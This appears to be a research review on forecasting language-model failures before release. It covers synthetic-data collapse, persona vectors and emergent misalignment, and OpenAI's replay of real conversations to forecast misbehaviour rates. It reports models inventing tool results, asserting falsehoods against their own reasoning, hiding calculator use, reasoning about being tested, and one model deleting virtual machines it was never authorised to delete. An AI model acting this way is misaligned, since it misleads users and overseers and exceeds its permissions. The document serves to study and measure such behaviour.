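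Even with the alarm set at a halving of entropy, the run with 10% real text triggered it at generation 2, two generations earlier than the run that collapsed. Its perplexity peaked at 34.0 and then fell to 29.7, slightly better than where it had started, so this was a false alarm by Zhang's definition of visible collapse. The alarm could be considered correct if collapse means a loss of variety, but entropy would then be measuring the decay itself, not giving advance warning of it. Entropy also recovered, reaching 2.21 by generation 10.

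Two uneventful runs, one of which raised a false alarm, are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Under Mullett's rule, that rate must be between 3% and 7%, so a test needs at least 15 uneventful runs for a single false alarm to fall within the range. His film recommender had plenty of cases, with 4,755 uneventful users and 35,584 whose recommendations collapsed. None of the 105 settings of standard warning methods fell within the range. The closest raised false alarms for 1.4% of the uneventful users and caught only 11% of the collapses.

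The recommender also shows how much a pattern of warning signs can depend on the measurement window. Mullett expected growing amplification of disturbances, more persistence and less diversity before a collapse. Over a 50-step window, all three differed slightly from the uneventful cases in the expected direction. With 40 steps, amplification differed in the opposite direction, and with 60 steps the other two signs disappeared. Mullett had fixed the 50-step window in advance, which guards against cherry-picking, but someone monitoring a new system wouldn't know which window to use. He also found that curves digitised from Shumailov's model-collapse experiments matched the expected pattern, but he did not count false alarms there.

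### Acting on the warning

An early warning could still be useful if acting on it produced better models. Zhang's regulator multiplies the planned share of synthetic data by the square of the fraction of entropy that remains, so when entropy has halved, the share falls to a quarter of what was planned. On TinyStories, the regulated runs ended with an average perplexity of 11.91, and none collapsed.

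A constant synthetic share of 27%, which matched the regulator's average, gave a better perplexity of 10.94. Zhang objects that nobody would have known to choose 27% in advance, and that an adaptive method should do better when the quality of the data changes. The first point is fair, though a cruder guess of 50% also prevented collapse, with a perplexity of 13.72. The experiments do not test the second point.

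Another control gives stronger evidence against entropy as a warning signal. Zhang randomly shuffled the regulator's settings so that they no longer responded to the model's current entropy, and perplexity averaged 11.56, about the same as with the regulator. If entropy were a useful guide to when to intervene, shuffling should have raised perplexity. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using less synthetic text, regardless of when.

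Zhang also used checkpoints from one of the unprotected runs to test whether models become harder to repair as they decay. After a short repair with 0.5% real data, the checkpoints from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 had perplexities of 63.9, 57.3, 92.0 and 123.9. Repair was easiest at generation 4, the median generation at which the hidden warning appeared, and harder at generation 6, when the median run had visibly collapsed. A longer repair with 10% real data brought all four checkpoints to perplexities between 37 and 41, so even late repair worked at this scale.

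Entropy also fell before accuracy when image classifiers trained on labels they had generated. But Zhang sharpened those labels to make them more confident, which lowers entropy whether or not the labels are right. All of this evidence comes from one preprint with small models, and none of it establishes that an internal measurement works better than carefully monitoring perplexity and the data mix.

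### Fluent text and wrong facts

Perplexity and entropy are averages over ordinary text, and a model can keep writing well while it loses facts. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge collapse. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model from Google, on blocks of Wikipedia text in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the material was synthetic. They trained each generation for only half a pass over the data, so that changes would be gradual, and tested it on 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects.

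They describe three stages. At first the model answers reliably. Then its accuracy falls, but its answers still follow the question's format and sound confident. Finally its outputs become incoherent, and accuracy drops to 28% or less, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With 25% synthetic text, the second stage began late in the run. With 50% it began around the middle, and with 100% it began early and was followed by the third stage.

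One example is a question about what united two groups in ancient India, and the correct option is "Brahminic orthodoxy". The table gives the probability that the model assigned to its own answer.

| Generation | 25% synthetic | 50% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wrong, 0.772 | wrong, 0.772 | wrong, 0.772 |
| 1 | right, 0.938 | right, 0.950 | right, 0.815 |
| 4 | right, 0.996 | right, 0.875 | off topic, 0.563 |
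| 6 | right, 0.994 | wrong, 0.901 | off topic, 0.089 |
| 11 | wrong, 0.857 | wrong, 0.981 | gibberish, 0.001 |

In the middle column, the model was more confident in its wrong answer at generation 11 than it had ever been in the right one. A warning based on low confidence would have flagged the gibberish, which is already obvious from the output, but missed the confident error. This is a single question, and the model got it wrong even before any training on synthetic text, so the example illustrates the stages but can't tell us how common they are.

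Real held-out text was a better guide to the model's decline than any measure computed from its own output, and some of those measures were misleading. With 100% synthetic text, the model's perplexity on its own writing stayed level from generation 5 to generation 10, while its perplexity on real text rose. A score for whether the answer logically agreed with the reference answer improved late in the collapse, because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the reference.

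Keisha and colleagues also slowed the loss by choosing training text related to the test subject. With passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 with general text. Over 14 generations, that is a loss of 0.8 points instead of 11.7. The comparison covers only that subject, so it doesn't measure what happened to the model's other knowledge.

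When the failure became visible depended on the prompt. With 50% synthetic text, accuracy on American history collapsed at generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, at generation 7 with a plain question and at generation 8 with a request for a short answer. A warning at generation 5 would therefore have come one, two or three generations before the collapse for the same model.

The exact accuracies are doubtful because the reported averages for those three ways of asking are 41%, 58% and 72%, but the paper's graph of the same experiment goes no higher than 35%. The tests also used only 100 questions. At an accuracy near 45%, the standard error is about 5 points, so a decline of 0.84 points per generation takes about 12 generations to exceed two standard errors. Asking the same questions each time reduces that noise, but a developer who wants to notice lost facts early would still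 do better by asking thousands of questions than by looking for a subtler internal signal.

### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning data exist before training begins, so a forecaster can examine them in advance, which was not possible with the recursive loops. But the data can change behaviour in areas they never mention. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset for business skills and found after deployment that the data had made the model more dishonest.

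*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool for predicting such shifts. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To find the direction for malice, researchers have the model answer the same questions both when instructed to be evil and when instructed to be harmless. Another model grades the answers, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The vector is the average activation at a chosen layer over the evil answers, minus the average over the harmless ones. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the trait stronger.

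To screen a dataset, the researcher takes each training prompt $x_i$ and compares the response in the dataset, $y_i$, with the response that the model would have written anyway, $\hat y_i$. If $a$ stands for the average activations over a response and $v$ for the persona vector, the projection difference is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat y_i)\bigr)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

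Suppose that $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), the dataset's responses average (4, 5) and the model's own responses average (3, 2). The projections onto $v$ are 6.4 and 3.4, so $\Delta P$ is 3. A positive value means that the trait is stronger in the data than in the model's own responses, and it predicts that training will move the model towards the trait. Subtracting the projection of the model's own responses matters because some prompts evoke a trait whatever the answer. Like a geometric marker, $\Delta P$ gives a ranking, not an expected rate of bad answers.

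These directions exist long before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished model. The malice vector's effect levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, but the humour vector was barely usable by the end of pretraining.

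A developer could therefore list traits to watch before choosing any fine-tuning data. But a screen based on the earliest vectors could rank datasets differently from one based on the final vectors, because the two sets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering and did not try to forecast the effects of fine-tuning.

### Simulating training without training

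In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict rates. They run the model on the candidate data before fine-tuning, average its activations at the last token of each example, and add a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions. The altered model is supposed to behave as the fine-tuned one would. For Qwen3-14B, this took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

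Some of the datasets came from work on hidden preferences, in which training on innocuous examples makes a model favor pandas or Ronald Reagan even though the examples mention neither. Others consisted of harmless instructions or computer code, and for these the researchers measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to hostile prompts. All figures in the table are percentages for Qwen3-14B.

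| Behaviour and training data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Prefers New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Prefers Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Prefers the UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Unsafe answers, instructions that discuss safety | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Unsafe answers, instructions that don't | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
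| Unsafe answers, secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Unsafe answers, insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The method predicted the direction of change correctly in seven of the eight rows, but its predictions of size were only slightly better than a baseline forecast of no change. On the four preferences, it missed by 40.5 percentage points on average, compared with 46 for the baseline. On unsafe answers, it missed by 4.0 points, compared with 4.2. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the actual value fell almost to zero.

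Even these figures overstate how well the method would forecast. Wang and colleagues tried multiples of the average activation from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, whereas a real forecaster would have to choose the multiple before seeing the outcome. For Reagan, a multiple of 2 gave predictions of around 20%, while a multiple of 3 made the model produce nonsense and gave predictions between 0% and 12%. Real datasets also mix ordinary examples with problematic ones, and Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work.

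### One dataset, two training methods

Forecasting from the data and the original model means assuming that the training method doesn't matter much. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a case where it matters a great deal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition whose size depends on its rank. LoRA is more common and takes fewer computing resources.

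With LoRA, 3.4% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Lower ranks increased the rate, from 1.3% at rank 64 to 10.4% at rank 1 in a separate series of runs. LoRA also moved the model's activations towards the direction for misalignment, with a cosine of 0.17 at rank 1, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away, with a cosine of −0.10. A projection difference computed before training would have been identical for all of these runs, so it could not have predicted which ones would become misaligned.

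A trial run on a smaller model would not have helped either. The 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank, with no peak at low ranks. Full fine-tuning also lost its advantage when the examples were instead openly bad medical advice, producing misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model can learn to write insecure code in two ways. If it has enough freedom to change its weights, it builds a separate solution for bad code; otherwise, it strengthens an existing tendency towards bad behaviour, which also produces bad code. They used this idea to build a probe that correctly ranked four datasets by how much broad misalignment they caused under full fine-tuning. A random ranking of four datasets would be correct one time in 24, so the result is promising but needs testing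 on more datasets.

In at least some runs, the direction contributes causally to misbehaviour. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small set of such directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data. Yet when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from their direction during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Removing a component is different from pushing against it, but a forecaster still can't assume that less movement along a direction means less misbehaviour.

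Nadaf also used the direction in which the first step of fine-tuning moves the weights to calculate how much that step would raise the probability of pre-written misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Across groups of prompts, this forecast correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change in those probabilities up to 375 steps later.

Most of that correlation arose because some prompts are easier to move than others, whatever the training data. The first-step signal only slightly separated insecure code from the same code presented as teaching material. An ordinary chat dataset scored higher than insecure code, so a developer using the signal to reject datasets would have rejected the chat data first. The models' answers did not follow the forecast. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching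 version.

### Predicting one behaviour from another

Some regularities in fine-tuning need no access to activations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same trait in others, such as home repairs. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of bad answers in the trained domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another. They found approximately

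$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. In a made-up case with $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 16% of the time. At 84% on medicine, the forecast for repairs rises to about 34%.

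For each pair of domains, models of different sizes and families fell close to the same line. To test its forecasts, the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

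The line was nearly the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning, which seems to contradict Drake and Eberstadt. The results probably differ because of the data. Mukherjee and colleagues used openly unsafe advice, and its effects spread under either method. The large difference between methods appeared with insecure code, where the examples don't state a harmful intent. The slope did depend on which layers the developer trained. For medicine and home repairs, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did.

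That result complicates forecasts based on directions. Adding a direction for unsafe behaviour worked best in the middle layers, but its effect on the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. So knowing the layer where a trait is easiest to evoke does not let us predict how far training at that layer will spread it.

Mukherjee's forecast can only be made after fine-tuning, because it needs the rate of bad answers in the trained domain. That still leaves time before release, and behaviour in the trained domain may itself be an early sign. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that as the share of incorrect code in the training data increased, failures on coding tests rose above normal first, and broader misbehaviour may have followed at a slightly higher share. If a developer can easily test the other domain, though, testing it directly is more reliable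 than using the forecast.

### Reading the data as a baseline

Instead of measuring activations, one can read the training data and predict its effects. Wang and colleagues argue that neither people nor leading language models can reliably spot the risk this way, but they used GPT-4o for that comparison, and newer models appear to do better. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for datasets of about 150 examples that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In 63% of trials on 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause. A leading language model was right in 86% of trials, and random guessing would be right in 50%.

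To justify the extra work, a screen based on persona vectors would have to beat that 86% or catch the cases that the reader misses. Ye and colleagues have released 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, many of which affect several model families. That is enough to compare the two approaches if the test also includes harmless datasets and sets the same false-alarm rate for both methods.

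## The view that simulated deployment is the better guide

Reading a training set may reveal which behaviours to look for, but before release a developer also wants to know how often each one will occur. Williams and colleagues argue that the most direct way to find out is to put the finished model into real conversations and count how often each behaviour appears.

Their method uses no weights or activations. If two networks pass the same tests but treat users differently, the developer doesn't need to know why, because the count comes from the network it plans to release. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the graders do read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this is text the model produces, not a measurement of its internal parts.

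The case against hand-made tests is that they cover only failures someone thought of, they over-represent difficult requests, and models can often recognise them as tests. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave, avoid some of these problems but can still miss changes. Four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts about extremism. In real use, their rates of extremist content were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Some of those rates probably come from a handful of cases, but with every model at 0.0%, the prompts couldn't have detected a change of any size.

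### Replaying conversations in five steps

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
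4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for each grader, and records the share of replies that the grader flags. If a grader flags 24 of 200,000 replies, for example, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of what the models do.

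Eleven of the 20 tracked categories were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blinded to the outcomes. Those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Which way the rates moved

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

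The gap between 92% and 54% is real but rests on only 13 cases. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were the extremism scores, which never moved and so counted as wrong. Without them, simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast, though simulation got all four right. For the 14 changes smaller than 1.5, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither was much better than chance.

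The forecasts of actual rates also look good at first. Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

But some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation with the real rates. The published rates for GPT-5.4 make it possible to compare simulation with a forecast that just copies the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The correlation is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for copying, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The table shows eight of the 20 categories, including the worst forecast and the best, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

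| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
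| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reasons that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

### Failing to beat a forecast of no change

Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers had registered the prediction that simulation would be more accurate than copying the old rates. To test it, they used a score that penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the real rate is $q$, the penalty is

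$$-\bigl(q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\bigr).$$

Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of the baseline, copying. If the two methods were equally good and each category's difference could as easily have favoured either, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about 66% of the time ($p = 0.6567$). The experiment therefore gives no evidence that simulation beats copying on average.

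Three categories largely determined this result, because the score gives common behaviours more weight. Simulation lost heavily on false statements of fact and calculator hacking, though its gain on invented tool results roughly offset its loss on false statements. Gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. A different score, or one better forecast, might have reversed the result, but the researchers chose this score in advance.

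Simulation did better when rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is the researchers' main defence, and it is reasonable, since a developer most needs a forecast when rates are about to change. However, selecting the large changes afterwards guarantees that the old rate will look like a bad forecast. Before release, the developer doesn't know which categories will change a lot, and has to decide whether a predicted change is real or an error in the simulation.

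Simulation's rate forecasts were better than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the Challenging Prompts, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. Simulation's forecast was 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. But the team corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

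The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, and these are the only ones it made entirely before GPT-5.4's release. They did not significantly beat either baseline, with $p$-values of 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts. After improving the simulation, the researchers filed new forecasts on 20 April, and the $p$-values fell to 0.20 and 0.006. They then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. Correcting the error raised the $p$-value against the old rates from 0.20 to 0.66. To their credit, Williams and colleagues disclose all of this.

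### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in this ChatGPT traffic. They later found it by auditing a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so the method could have revealed the behaviour before release. This is the best evidence that replay can find problems nobody was looking for, but it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

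The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behaviour. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about three. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

To find out where such errors come from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The model and the prefixes are the same, so any difference between these replies and the real ones must come from chance or the simulated environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from its own conversations with its replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of using older conversations.

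Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, the model's replay of its own conversations gives 10, and its replay of older conversations gives 15. The simulated environment halves the rate, and using older conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 1.33. Improving one part of the simulation can therefore make the forecast worse.

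For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software used in the live service, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The older prefixes were a smaller problem, and using only the latest conversations might reduce it further.

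Later results suggest that the environment has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, produced no calculator hacking. Given the earlier miss, that forecast should be checked after release.

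Checking the forecasts has been harder than the five steps imply. OpenAI also published simulated rates for GPT-5.5, with a warning that traffic and internal processing drift over time. By July 2026 it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates, and it promised to make such comparisons possible in future. GPT-5.4 is still the main public test of rate forecasts against a later deployment.

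### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, and OpenAI reports that this has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it was a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring it.

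| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. On the first, OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations, slightly below the figure for real ones. The copy's reasoning suggested that it recognised traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

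This is the method's clearest advantage, and the gap is too large to depend on how it was measured. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. A candidate model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring, because the predicted rate of reasoning about being tested (2.7 per 100,000) was close to the real rate (2.2).

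An average over ordinary traffic could also hide a problem in the conversations that matter most. If a user gives a model access to passwords and an obvious chance to misuse them, the model may treat the conversation as a possible test even when the user is real. Such conversations are rare, so they would barely affect a rate of 5%.

### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because the agent may call hundreds of tools that read or change files, and those files have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. So Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the response to each tool call.

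They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and it had read-only access to network services. To test realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of these aids, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of them, GPT-5.4 did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

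That result may somewhat overstate the simulator's realism, because the researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against a judge based on GPT-5.4. When OpenAI repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. Even a realistic simulation can be inaccurate, since a plausible tool response could still lead the agent to behave better or worse than the real one would have. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more relevant check, and when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

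The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 would, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size in its internal use. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it deleted three others without asking. The match is good evidence, but the simulation wasn't a pure forecast, because some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of Sol.

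OpenAI has continued to use the method. It simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. However, it also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer Astra's behaviour from its reasoning. If graders depend on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour they no longer notice.

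### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to release them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

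Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the graders had to work without it, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varies by behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis with more models, found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

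WildChat is much less useful for work with tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to such work than in the rest. This figure must use a different measure from their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, since most of those categories are the same six. Larger errors for work with tools are unsurprising, because about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages.

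Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973. They had not expected this, because Petri is designed to find rare and serious failures, and they suggest that both methods may partly measure the same general quality of a model. They also acknowledge that the judge was an OpenAI model and might favour other OpenAI models, although a second OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking. The WildChat ranking has not been tested as a forecast, because there is no private traffic from the other companies to check it against.

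Independent responses have so far offered commentary but no new tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the 92% and 54% figures but left out the failure to beat the old rates. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi went through the simulated results for that model and complained that the graph was hard to read. Another company could run the whole experiment on its own traffic, which would be more useful than further analysis of OpenAI's figures.

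### What replay cannot reach

Replay can only test a model on requests that people have already made. If a new model can operate a user's bank account, earlier conversations won't contain the requests that this ability makes possible. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about models with substantially new abilities. Replay also cannot detect very rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

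Harm that builds up over a long conversation is also hard to predict, because the candidate model writes only one reply. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns, but only in preliminary experiments. The forecast for emotional reliance, which one would expect to develop gradually, was too low by a factor of three. This error may have another cause, since the simulated environment also introduced errors.

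OpenAI tests for gradual harm separately, with simulated users who continue the conversation in response to what the model writes. On the mental health version, 99.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, compared with 82.0% of GPT-5.5's. On the self-harm version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 86.8%. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't estimate how often real conversations go wrong. Neither method covers a user whose habits change over months.

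Replay could help with changes to the surrounding software if the developer knows about them. Before adding an instruction to the system prompt, the developer could replay the same conversations with and without it. Replay would not have revealed the caching bug in Claude Code unless it had also reproduced the hour of inactivity that triggered the bug.

Training on recycled outputs is the hardest case, because the models that would decay don't exist yet. Replaying conversations through the current model would produce the same rates whatever mix of real and synthetic data its developer later chose. The developer could replay conversations through each successor before releasing it, to measure how far that model had already decayed. To forecast the decay earlier, the developer would have to train trial successors on the planned mix and replay the conversations through those.

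## What tests before release can and cannot establish

Developers test models before release using methods such as deployment simulation, benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), red-teaming (asking experts to provoke bad behaviour), and trials with a small share of users. Each test covers a limited number of inputs, so developers have to infer from the results what will happen once millions of people use the model.

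### From classifiers to open-ended answers

That argument is simplest for an image classifier. It chooses from a fixed list of labels, every test picture has a known label, and a program can count the matches. If the test pictures are a random sample of those it will classify after release, its test score is a fair estimate of its accuracy in use.

The estimate holds only for pictures of the same kind, as D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of them, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and 11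 points apart on the pixelated ones. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't have helped, because they found no reliable correlation between the two scores.

The same paper reports a similar problem in a medical system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies of the system gave almost equally well-calibrated risk estimates for the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. A hospital that had tested one copy on its own camera would therefore still have had to test the next copy.

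D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for any behaviour that the ordinary test score doesn't guarantee. A developer can compare accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types, or measure it on data from a new source. The developer can also change one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. Each test requires someone to think of the relevant group, source or detail first.

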